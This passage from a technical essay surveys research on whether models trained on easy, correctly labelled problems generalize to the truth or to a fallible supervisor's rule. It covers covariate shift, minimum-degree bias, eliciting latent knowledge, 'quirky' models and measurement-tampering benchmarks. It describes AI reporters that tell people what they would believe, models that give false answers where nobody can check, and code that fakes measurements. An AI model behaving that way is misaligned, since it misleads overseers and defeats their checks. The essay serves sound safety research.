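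The pair of tasks that Ben David and colleagues used against reweighting has a similar flaw built in. The problems are numbers from 0 to 1, and the learner again chooses a cutoff below which it answers 1. In training, the labels are 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. In use, only numbers above 0.9 occur. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, so the learner answers 0 for all of these. Reweighting moves the cutoff to the top of the range, so the learner answers 1. This cuts the error from 1 to 0 in the first task, where the labels in use match the training labels. In the second task the labels in use are the opposite, so reweighting raises the error from 0 to 1. That change in labels is a concept shift, which no number of unlabeled target problems could reveal.

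### Declining to answer

A learner that may abstain can have a guarantee even when the source and target distributions don't overlap. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) studies models that answer "yes", "no" or nothing. The learner sees labeled source problems and unlabeled target problems, and must make few errors on the target while abstaining on few problems from the source.

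An earlier algorithm for this task, by Shafi Goldwasser and others, trains a model, then looks for other rules in the class that agree with the model on the training data but disagree with it on target problems. It rejects the problems on which they disagree. With f* and s in the class, it would answer the 5,500 easy sums and reject the 4,500 that carry, with zero error against both the truth and the supervisor. The share of target problems such a learner rejects is at most its rejection rate on the source plus the total variation distance. That limit is 0.45 here, exactly the share the algorithm would reject.

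Kalai and Kanade propose Slice-and-Dice, which requires a less powerful learning procedure. It sorts problems by the model's answer, then searches each group for target problems that a rule in the class can distinguish from source problems. If the model has learned f*, then among the sums it labels "even", the supervisor's rule s labels "odd" exactly those that carry, so s detects the hard sums.

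The guarantee holds under both sets of labels because the model never has to give an answer that fits one set and not the other. But the model also leaves every hard sum unanswered, and the developer wanted help with those sums. Zhao describes a related approach, testable learning, in which the learner either returns a model with low target error or rejects the whole target sample. In the carry example, the learner would have to reject the sample.

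### When easy problems are enough

Some learners can go far beyond their training data with confidence, because they know the general form of the rule. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study a learner that chooses from a family of rules with d adjustable numbers, or parameters. They assume that the family contains the truth, which statisticians call a well-specified model. The learner picks the parameters that make the source labels most probable and ignores the target entirely. With high probability, its excess loss on the target (the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the true rule) is at most about

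Tr(I_target × I_source⁻¹) × log d / n

where n is the number of training examples, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and constants are left out. The matrices I_source and I_target are the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data from each distribution would determine the parameters. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Importance weighting is less efficient here, and it earns its place when the family does not contain the truth.

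The training and test distributions don't have to overlap. Suppose a quantity equals an unknown slope times x, plus random noise. A learner trains on x between 0 and 1 and has to predict the quantity for x between 10 and 11. The Fisher information is proportional to the average of x², which is 1/3 over the training range and 331/3 over the test range. This makes the bound 331 times as large as it would be without a shift, but it still shrinks toward 0 as n grows.

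Something similar can happen with the sums. Suppose a learner knows that the label gives the parity of the tens digit of m × (first number) + n × (second number), where m and n are whole numbers from 0 to 9. There are 100 such rules, and the supervisor's rule isn't one of them. The easy sums eliminate all but one. For example, 05 + 00 has the label "even", which rules out m = 2 because the total would be 10, whose tens digit is odd. Only m = n = 1, which is ordinary addition, fits all the easy labels, so the learner correctly labels every sum that carries.

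Now take a family that includes both rules. Let z be the parity of the two tens digits' sum and c the carry digit, and let the learner model the log-odds that a label is the opposite of z as

α + βc

The parameter α allows for occasional slips. A carry makes no difference if β is 0, which is the supervisor's rule, and flips the answer if β is large, which is the correct rule. On easy sums c is always 0, so the source data contain no information about β. The matrix I_source therefore has no inverse, and the theorem does not apply. If one training sum in 1,000 carried and had a correct label, the trace in the bound would be about 451, compared with 2 when the model is trained and used on the same distribution. The trace grows without limit as such sums become rarer.

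Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly realistic because large models can express almost any rule. But a model family rich enough to contain the true rule will often contain the supervisor's rule too. Their theorem also assumes that a single parameter setting fits the training data best, which tends not to hold for rich families.

A follow-up, *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025), drops this assumption. It allows many parameter settings to fit the source equally well and assumes that the true one is the simplest by some measure. The learner minimizes its loss plus a penalty for complexity. If the true setting is simpler than every other setting that fits by a fixed margin, the excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If some of the others are almost as simple, the excess loss still shrinks, but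 more slowly, provided that their parameters are also close to the true ones.

Their motivation came from image generators. They trained one on pictures of circles with four of the eight combinations of background, color and size, and it produced correct pictures for the other four. They then trained small networks to copy their input on the four training combinations. Networks forced to do something else on the other four ended up with larger weights than a network that had learned to copy.

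The intended rule was also the simplest in that experiment, but it isn't in the family with α and β. Suppose complexity is measured by α² + β², a common penalty on large weights. Easy sums don't constrain β, so minimizing the penalty sets it to 0, and the learner learns the supervisor's rule no matter how many easy sums it sees.

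## What decides which rule a model learns

When a developer trains a model only on easy problems, the labels fit both the truth and the supervisor's rule, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. For some simple networks, researchers have worked out which rule this bias selects, and it can be either one.

### The rule with the lowest degree

Two variables are enough to describe the forgotten-carry example. Let p be +1 if the two tens digits have an even sum and −1 if they have an odd one. Let c be +1 if the units digits don't carry and −1 if they do. If +1 stands for the label "even" and −1 for "odd", the two rules are

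f* = p × c

s = p

A carry multiplies the answer by −1, which flips it. On easy sums c is always +1, so both rules give p.

Every function of such variables equals exactly one weighted sum of products of the variables. Its degree is the number of variables in the longest product with a nonzero weight. Here f* has degree 2 and s has degree 1, so a learner that picks the lowest-degree rule that fits the easy labels will pick the supervisor's rule and get every hard sum wrong.

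A different kind of supervisor reverses the result. Suppose that no sum carries, so the truth is simply p, but some problems come with a worked solution that reaches the wrong answer. The supervisor trusts these solutions. Let m be +1 if a problem has no worked solution and −1 if it has one. Then

f* = p

s = p × m

The easy problems are those without a worked solution, where m is always +1. The same learner again picks p, but p is now the truth, so it answers correctly even when the worked solution misleads the supervisor.

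A model biased toward low-degree rules leaves out a variable that never changed in training if a simpler rule fits the training data without it. The model therefore repeats a supervisor's mistakes when they come from overlooking something relevant, but not when they come from reacting to something irrelevant.

### Inputs that never change in training

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks learn when training covers some of the possible inputs completely and leaves out the rest. An input that stays at +1 throughout training, like c, is the simplest case. If a function f fits the training data, so does

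f + (1 − c) × Δ

for any function Δ, because 1 − c is 0 on every training example. Starting from the truth, p × c, and choosing Δ = p gives the supervisor's rule.

Abbe and colleagues rank the functions that fit the training data by the sum of squared weights on the longest products, breaking ties with the same sum on the next longest, and so on. The function that ranks lowest is the minimum-degree interpolator, and there is always exactly one.

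Their main theorem concerns random-features models, which are two-layer networks where only the output weights are trained and the first layer's weights stay at their random starting values. It assumes that the target depends on a fixed number of the d inputs and that the hidden units can express products of that many variables. With enough hidden units, gradient descent starting from zero then reaches the minimum-degree interpolator, up to an error that vanishes as d grows.

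The reason is that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, measured by their sum of squares. A product of k variables has a squared weight of only about 1/dᵏ in a random hidden unit, so putting that product into the output costs about dᵏ. In the carry example, consider the mixtures (1 − α)p + αpc, all of which fit the easy data. Leaving out constants, their cost is

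(1 − α)²d + α²d²

This is smallest at α = 1/(1 + d). With 15 inputs, α is 1/16. On a hard sum, c is −1, so the output is (1 − 2α)p = 0.875p, and its sign is the supervisor's answer. In general, the sign gives the supervisor's answer if α is below ½ and the true answer if α is above ½.

Abbe and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on their starting weights, two kinds of linear network ignore an input that stays fixed in training. They then ran experiments on Transformers, the type of network behind language models. One target was the product of two inputs, x₀x₁, and training omitted every case in which both were −1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training cases is x₀ + x₁ − 1, and the Transformer came very close to learning it. In the missing cases, this function gives −3 instead of the correct 1. A network with four hidden layers and a two-layer "mean-field" network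 had a weaker bias toward low-degree functions and kept part of the higher-degree term. Large learning rates could weaken this bias further.

Those experiments used a Transformer in which every position can draw on every other. Language models usually have causal attention, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues tested this version on a task with exactly the structure of the carry example: a product of two inputs, one of which stays at +1 in training, among 16 inputs in all. They tried it with and without position embeddings, which are numbers that tell the network where each input stands. The averages of α over ten runs include these:

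| Positions of the two inputs | Position of the fixed input | α without position embeddings | α with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 14 and 15 | 14 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 14 and 15 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

If p and c were the two inputs, the averages would put the model on the supervisor's side in every row except the top one. In the top row, they would do so only without position embeddings. Moving the fixed input by one position changes α from 0.55 to −0.02, although the task is the same.

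Irrelevant inputs can also affect which rule a model learns. A Transformer trained on a product of four inputs, one of them fixed, almost recovered the true function when it received only those four. When it also received a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the lower-degree rule instead. Real problem statements contain many details that don't affect the answer, so the setting with irrelevant inputs is probably more realistic.

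The bias also helps explain why networks fail on longer problems than they trained on. For example, if the target is the product of four inputs, each 1 or −1, and at most one input is −1 in training, then the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3 fits every training example. But when all four inputs are −1, it gives −7 instead of 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that such a substitute exists whenever the maximum number of −1 inputs in training is smaller than the number of inputs in the product.

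A developer who knows something about the target can counteract the bias. Abbe and colleagues knew in advance that one target, a sum of 15 triple products, had a symmetry, so they penalized the Transformer for changing its answer when they shuffled the inputs. Its error on the missing cases fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

### Simple in what terms?

The pattern is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, proved that random-features models still reach the lowest possible degree if their random weights are small enough. They also found exceptions when the weights are the usual size. In one exception, the target was the constant 1 and an input x₁ was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree answer is the constant, but the model approaches 3/5 + (2/5)x₁ as it grows.

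They also trained a Transformer to multiply two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each of which could be −1, 0 or 1. In every training example at least one of the two was 1. The lowest-degree function that fits is x₁ + x₂ − 1. With a moderate learning rate, the Transformer instead settled near

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂²)

This equals the smaller of the two numbers on these inputs, although its degree of 4 makes it look like an odd thing to learn. If one number is 1, the highest possible value, the product is the other number, which is also the smaller one. The Transformer had found a rule that is short to state in words but wrong, since it gives −1 for −1 times −1.

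No measure of simplicity works for every task. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for learners that train on small problems and then face larger ones. Any two rules that agree on the small problems have the same average error over all the labeling functions that fit those problems. Likewise, averaged over the 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ labeling functions that fit all the easy sums, a model that always carries and one that never carries each get half of the hard sums right. Success therefore has to come from a bias that suits the task. The theorem doesn't predict failure on real tasks, because nearly all the functions in the average follow no simple pattern.

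Chen and colleagues show how a network's design can supply such a bias. In a simplified attention layer, they compare weights that depend on absolute positions with weights that depend only on the distance between positions. Training on short inputs leaves the absolute weights for later positions at zero, so the model ignores whatever appears there. A weight for a given distance applies at every position, so what the layer learns on short inputs carries over to long ones. They also design a more elaborate position embedding that measures distances relative to markers such as the plus sign. After long training on four-digit addition, a Transformer with this embedding added five-digit numbers almost perfectly.

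The features a network already computes can have a similar effect. Let t be +1 if the tens digit of the actual sum is even and −1 if it is odd. The supervisor's rule is p, which equals t × c because t = p × c and c × c = 1. For a learner that receives t and c, the true answer has degree 1 and the supervisor's rule has degree 2. This learner gets every hard sum right, for the same reason that a learner given p and c gets them all wrong.

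A network might compute both p and t. Suppose that its last layer receives them at strengths u and v, as the numbers up and vt, and that gradient descent trains only the two weights on these numbers, starting from zero. On easy sums p and t are equal. The smallest weights that fit the labels give the output

(u²p + v²t) / (u² + v²)

Both rules have degree 1 here, so salience, meaning how strongly the network represents each feature, decides between them. On hard sums p = −t, so the stronger feature determines the answer. If t is twice as strong as p, the output is 0.2p + 0.8t, which is 0.6t on a hard sum, and every label is correct, whereas every label is wrong if p is twice as strong as t.

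### What pretraining makes available

A large language model has already learned many features from text before a developer trains it on easy problems. The developer usually doesn't know how strong the relevant features are, so arguments about such models are less exact.

One reason to expect a model to learn the true rule is that it may already represent the truth. A model that has learned to add from ordinary text already has something like t, and researchers can often read from a model's internal activity whether a simple statement is true. The easy labels then only have to teach the model which of its conclusions to report. Correct addition also uses the same procedure at every level of difficulty, including for sums that carry. To imitate the forgetful supervisor, the model would have to suppress a step it knows.

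Another reason is that many human errors follow no neat rule. Suppose a supervisor gets 1,000 of the 10,000 sums wrong, with no pattern. Specifying which ones takes about 4,700 bits on top of the rule for addition. A learner with any preference for simplicity would not add such a list. But this argument applies only to irregular errors, because a systematic error such as forgetting the carry can be described in one line.

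Pretraining could also favor the supervisor's rule, because people wrote most of the text and a model that predicts it well has to predict their mistakes too. If a popular belief is false, the model may represent both the fact and what people usually say. Labels from people who share the belief fit what people usually say at least as well as they fit the fact. A model that is better at predicting people also has less to learn to imitate a supervisor.

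Simplicity may also favor imitation, depending on how one measures it. In 2015, Christiano considered a system that labels videos. It could predict which label a person would choose, or it could relate the video directly to what the label describes. Christiano expected a search for the shortest program to favor predicting the person, and a search for the smallest circuit to favor the direct approach. A program that simulates a person may be short even if it runs for a very long time, but a circuit has to lay out every step of the computation, so a circuit for the same simulation would be large.

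### Penalties on the human simulator

In their report on the AI system that guards a diamond, Christiano and colleagues described two rules a model could learn. The direct translator reports the predictor's conclusions, and the human simulator reports a viewer's conclusions. Both fit the easy answers equally well, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favor the direct translator, but they found a possible counterexample to every proposal.

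**Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Common techniques that discourage complexity, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or stopping training early, might therefore favor the translator. But the translator can become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the human simulator's complexity depends only on the person's model, so at some predictor size the simulator becomes the simpler option. For example, if the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, counting the people in a room may be fairly easy. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the translator needs a much longer definition of "person".

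**Computation time.** A penalty on computation would favor the translator if the translator could just look up each answer, since the human simulator has to reason through the person's whole model to answer even one question. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to examine a great many of them for each question, while the human simulator's work stays the same if the training questions don't require reasoning that is too hard. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the others, because reasoning about the world can take a huge amount of computation and the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They left open whether a clever choice of training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

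**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor computes the video last, after it has worked out what happens in the vault. The human simulator needs the video, but the translator can use an earlier variable, such as the location of the diamond. Training could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that leads to the variables it reads. It would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

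In the counterexample, a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is still uncertain. A reporter can limit its computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training questions, the penalty favors a reporter that misses the theft.

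Training could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator would, because it needs only the video, while a translator fits just one predictor. But a human simulator could check whether it is attached to the expected predictor and produce nonsense if it isn't. This check is easy to add if the predictor is simple to describe, as a huge simulation built from a few physical laws would be. Another penalty could target answers that look inconsistent across similar situations, such as reporting tampering only where it is visible. A reporter might then learn to produce answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, though Christiano and colleagues thought their argument against this penalty was far from conclusive.

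In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, held a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Some rewarded reporters for varied answers, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter can also earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

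Another proposal was to train against answers that jump when almost nothing in the vault has changed. The example was a series of thefts in which a screen with a false picture slides in front of the camera, faster each time. Once the screen moves too fast for the camera to catch, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might store its conclusions in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, and then honest answers would jump too.

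Despite the counterexamples in the original report, Christiano had estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some training strategy works even in the worst case.

### Davis and Turner on learning label errors

In Zack Davis's dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* (2024), two characters debate how much such possibilities should worry anyone, given how real networks behave. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that the people rating a model's answers will make mistakes, so training favors a model of the raters over the goal they have in mind. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible as philosophy but points to an experiment with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Networks still learned to read the digits when each correct label came with twenty noisy ones, provided the correct label was slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings should do more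 than slightly reduce performance.

In the comments, alignment researcher John Wentworth answered with Yudkowsky's argument that human errors are regular and predictable, so the best prediction of human ratings includes the errors. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the noise result held even when the wrong labels favored digits that are easy to confuse. He also cited experiments by Burns and colleagues in which larger models copied fewer of a weak supervisor's mistakes.

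Wentworth objected that the correct label was never outnumbered in the biased-noise tests. When one wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Up to that point, a network could learn the error rates exactly and still score well, because the researchers counted only its top answer. Turner thought that if networks learned describable errors, their performance should have worsened noticeably as the errors became more common, and that it had not. Someone pointed out in a later reply that accuracy did fall sooner than Wentworth's explanation predicts, possibly because noisy labels give a network less usable data.

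Wentworth's threshold is essentially the one that Friedl and colleagues use to define a learnable mistake, and it applies separately to each kind of problem that a network can distinguish. Suppose a supervisor labels all 10,000 sums and always forgets the carry. Then a majority of the labels (55%) are correct, but every label on a sum that needs a carry is wrong, and a network that can detect a carry can fit those labels perfectly. If the same share of errors fell at random on every kind of sum, none of the errors would be learnable. Wentworth's objection is about concentrated errors like the forgotten carry, while Turner's reassuring evidence is about scattered ones.

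Neither kind of error occurs when all the training labels are correct, so the noise experiments don't show which rule a network learns when several fit the labels equally well. Davis gives more relevant examples. Networks trained on part of the addition table for a fixed prime modulus, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, learned an algorithm that also works for the rest of the table. But a game-playing agent that had learned to collect a coin at the right edge of each level kept heading for the right edge after researchers moved the coin. Davis concluded that the outcome depends on details such as pretraining, regularization and when training stops, and admitted to not yet properly understanding the argument about systematic errors.

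## Experiments in which both rules are known

Researchers can work out on paper which rule some small networks learn from easy problems. For a large language model they have to run an experiment, and many experiments can't tell the truth apart from a rival rule. One that can needs:

- correct labels on the hard problems
- a known rival rule, which gives the correct answers on easy problems and different answers on many hard ones
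- a model that is able to follow either rule on the hard problems

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on sums that don't require carrying, then asks it whether the tens digit of 37 + 58 is even or odd. The correct answer is "odd", but a supervisor who forgets to carry would say "even". An experimenter who can't add won't know which is which. One who can add but doesn't know the supervisor's habit will see "even" as just a mistake and may blame weak arithmetic. A model that can't detect a carry will also answer "even", whichever rule its training favored.

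The experimenter can check whether the model is able to learn each rule by training two copies directly on hard sums, one with the correct labels and one with the supervisor's. If the copy trained on correct labels still fails on new hard sums, the original model's failure is not evidence that it learned the supervisor's rule instead of the correct one. Experiments in which a larger model learns from a weak supervisor's mistaken labels measure something else, because the two rules already disagree in training.

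### Accuracy on hard questions

Hase and colleagues had correct labels for their hard questions but no rival rule. They used the science, mathematics and computing questions from MMLU, as well as school science questions (ARC), yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). They added a model-based measure of difficulty to their six human ones. It counts a question as hard if weaker models trained on the task give its correct answer a low probability.

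They gave correctly labeled easy questions to Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta, in three ways. They put eight or ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuned a small set of added weights, or trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The last two methods used 160 examples. For each method they compared accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and after none:

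share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after easy − accuracy after none) / (accuracy after hard − accuracy after none)

For instance, if a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

With examples in the prompt, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every human measure of difficulty. On ARC and MMLU, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Fine-tuning gave similar results except on GSM8K, where easy data did worse. On MMLU, model size made little difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The difference in difficulty between training and test questions mattered more. On college-level test questions, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade ones recovered 57%.

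Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones if the hard questions' labels contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues assumed that labelers get hard questions wrong twice as often as easy ones, and added errors to the MMLU training labels in that ratio. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a probe trained on easy questions was more accurate on hard questions than one trained on hard questions. Such error rates are realistic, since experts answer at most about 72% of the questions correctly on one graduate-level science test. But the errors were added at an assumed rate, whereas a supervisor with a consistent misconception would have produced a pattern of errors that the probe could learn.

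The results are good news for anyone who has to train on easy data. They still don't show that the truth won against a supervisor's rule, because nobody recorded what a fallible supervisor would have answered on the hard questions. Let A be the share of hard questions that the model answers correctly, and a the share that the supervisor would answer correctly. The questions that both get right make up at most a of the total, so

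share that the model gets right and the supervisor gets wrong ≥ A − a

If the model's accuracy A is no greater than the supervisor's accuracy a, accuracy alone doesn't show that the model avoids any of the supervisor's mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts get 89.8% of MMLU questions right. A model that copied all of such an expert's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 89.8%. But on sums that require carrying, the supervisor that forgets to carry scores 0, so every correct answer is evidence that the model isn't following that supervisor's rule.

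They suggest that a few easy examples encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which shouldn't depend on how hard a question is. They also tested whether the examples merely show the model what format to answer in. Trivially simple examples in the right format gave different results from real ones, so format alone doesn't explain the effect. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions and answers during pretraining. Memorized answers would make the model more likely to answer these questions truthfully, but wouldn't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

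### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues looked for the same kind of transfer in finer steps and found much less of it. Their difficulty estimates rest on the Rasch model, in which a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins by estimated difficulty. Then they fine-tuned seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

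Training on one bin helped most on neighboring bins. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their performance dropped quickly from the sixth bin onward. When the training and test bins were far apart, a fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models showed almost none. On ARC, training on any bin changed accuracy very little.

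This lowers expectations for large jumps in difficulty, but it conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to. Hase and colleagues divided the gain from easy data by the gain from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues reported the gain itself. A gain of one percentage point looks like a failure when reported alone, but it is 80% of the gain from hard data if hard data would have added only 1.25 points. Kordi and colleagues couldn't calculate that share because every bin served as both training and test data, and they had to leave out training and testing on the same bin.

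The two groups also mean different things by "hard". One ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is a third-grade question, but it was in the hardest bin, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong.

A fall in accuracy does not show that a model has learned a rival rule. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned models on the official solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems, all of the models became less accurate, even though the solutions were correct. The researchers avoided this problem by replacing the official solutions with correct ones sampled from the models themselves, which suggests that the style of the text caused the drop.

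### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe can fail to generalize even when the model's activations contain the answer. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

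Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements and tested them on more complicated ones, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on one-step equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 did well on other one-step equations, much worse on two-step equations and worse again on three-step ones. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained much of the information needed, but training on the easier labels had not produced a probe that used it.

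This decline is some evidence against a single representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty. But Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked only for rules that a linear probe can express. Their harder statements were also longer, which could account for some of the decline.

One of their tests happens to contain a rival rule. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" could learn whether the sentence is true or whether the city and the country belong together. The two rules give the same answer for every sentence of this form and opposite answers for every sentence with a "not" in it. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although Paris and Australia don't belong together. The word "not" plays the same role as the carry, since it never appears in training and reverses the correct answer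 when it appears later.

In layers 4 to 10 of the model's 32, the probe scored almost perfectly on the plain sentences and about 0 on the negated ones, as it would if it checked only whether the city and country match. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences also scored well on the negated ones. The labels were the same for every layer, so the choice of layer determined which rule the probe learned. The score near 0 also shows that the probe wasn't guessing, since guessing would have produced a score of about 0.5.

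### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a rival rule into the models. They prepared 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question a correct label and a second label that follows a systematic mistake. They then fine-tuned eight open models on each dataset separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model should give the correct label if the name Alice appears in the prompt and the mistaken one if the name is Bob. In the addition dataset, a sum counts as true under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high, so 34 + 52 = 96 is true and 34 + 52 = 86 is false.

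The researchers counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For arithmetic they went by the size of the smaller number, for cities by population, and for some of the language tasks by how poorly a family of other models did. In the main test they trained probes on a quirky model's activations for Alice's easy questions, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. The training labels fit two rules:

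f*(x) = the correct answer to the question

s(x) = the answer the model is about to give

In these experiments, the model's own output takes the place of the fallible supervisor's label, s. This output matches the true answer in Alice's prompts. In Bob's prompts, the model is about to give Bob's answer, so a probe that has learned s repeats Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes against a floor and a ceiling, both measured against the truth. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, which averaged 0.53 on hard questions. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best method read the activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the prompt, and reached 0.79, or 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. It recovered 89% of the gap when the researchers trained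 and tested on questions of all difficulties, so the shortfall comes partly from the jump in difficulty and partly from the change of name.

The average covers a wide spread:

| Dataset | The question | What Bob's rule checks instead | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero | 92% |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
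| Multiplication | Is this product correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high | 88% |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word like "not" | 86% |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Squaring | Is this square correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high | 75% |
| Modular addition | Is this sum correct modulo 113? | Whether its first digit is one too high | 73% |
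| Subtraction | Is this difference correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high | 49% |
| Science | Is this the right answer? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

Three datasets are missing from the table. The easy questions about city populations all had the same label, so a probe could not be trained on them. For capital cities and book authors, the floor and the ceiling were nearly equal, and dividing by the difference gave meaningless shares of −103% and −276%. The fine-tuned models had not properly learned Bob's mistakes on these two datasets. For modular addition, the 73% is a share of a small range. The ceiling was only 0.60, so the models had barely learned the right answers even in Alice's prompts.

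On average, though, the models still represented the correct answer while giving Bob's. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap.

As with negation, the results depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore tested the probes on held-out data like the training data and picked the earliest layer whose margin over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. This procedure needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but they proposed it partly because they had seen that middle layers generalize better, which they could tell only because they had correct labels for Bob's questions.

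They also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applying them to Alice's. These probes didn't switch to tracking the model's output either. Probes on the chosen layers apparently continued to track whichever kind of answer their labels described, true or mistaken, when the name changed. This is encouraging for a developer whose easy labels are correct, but it isn't evidence that probes tend to track the truth regardless of their labels.

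Another method was designed to detect when the model had stopped answering truthfully. It recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions and flagged questions whose scores were far from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did worst on capitals, authors and science questions, where the models' behavior differed less between the two names. This suggests that the detectors were picking up more than an unfamiliar name.

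The main reservation about these results is that Mallen and colleagues trained both rules into the models. The fine-tuning data paired Alice's name with correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones, so each model had a clear, recently learned representation of the truth for a probe to find. Developers can't provide such data for problems that are too hard for people to label. The type of fine-tuning may have helped too. Excluding the largest model, the best method recovered 76% of the gap when fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights, and 69% when it adjusted every weight.

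Bob's answers are wrong on easy questions as well as hard ones, so the two rules disagree on both, unlike the rules in the carry example. Whether the model answers truthfully depends on the name in the prompt, not on the question's difficulty. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a single mechanism that gives false answers only on questions people can't check, but they did not test that case.

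### Measurements that code can fool

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment with a rival rule that gives wrong answers only on the harder examples. It turns the story of the guarded diamond into short Python programs. Each program puts a Diamond object into a list that serves as the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code. Finally, three measurements check how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

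The true label is whether the Diamond object is still in the list. The rival rule is whether all three measurements come out positive. The trusted set comes from 29 code templates in which the measurements can't be faked, so the two rules always agree there. The untrusted set uses those templates and 76 others. In one of its programs, the protector has already overwritten the functions that report shine and contents when the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

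Roger and colleagues made three more datasets along the same lines:

- Stories describe an AI system that has to reach a profit target, and the measurements are what an auditor would find. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcomes, so the labels are only as good as its judgment.
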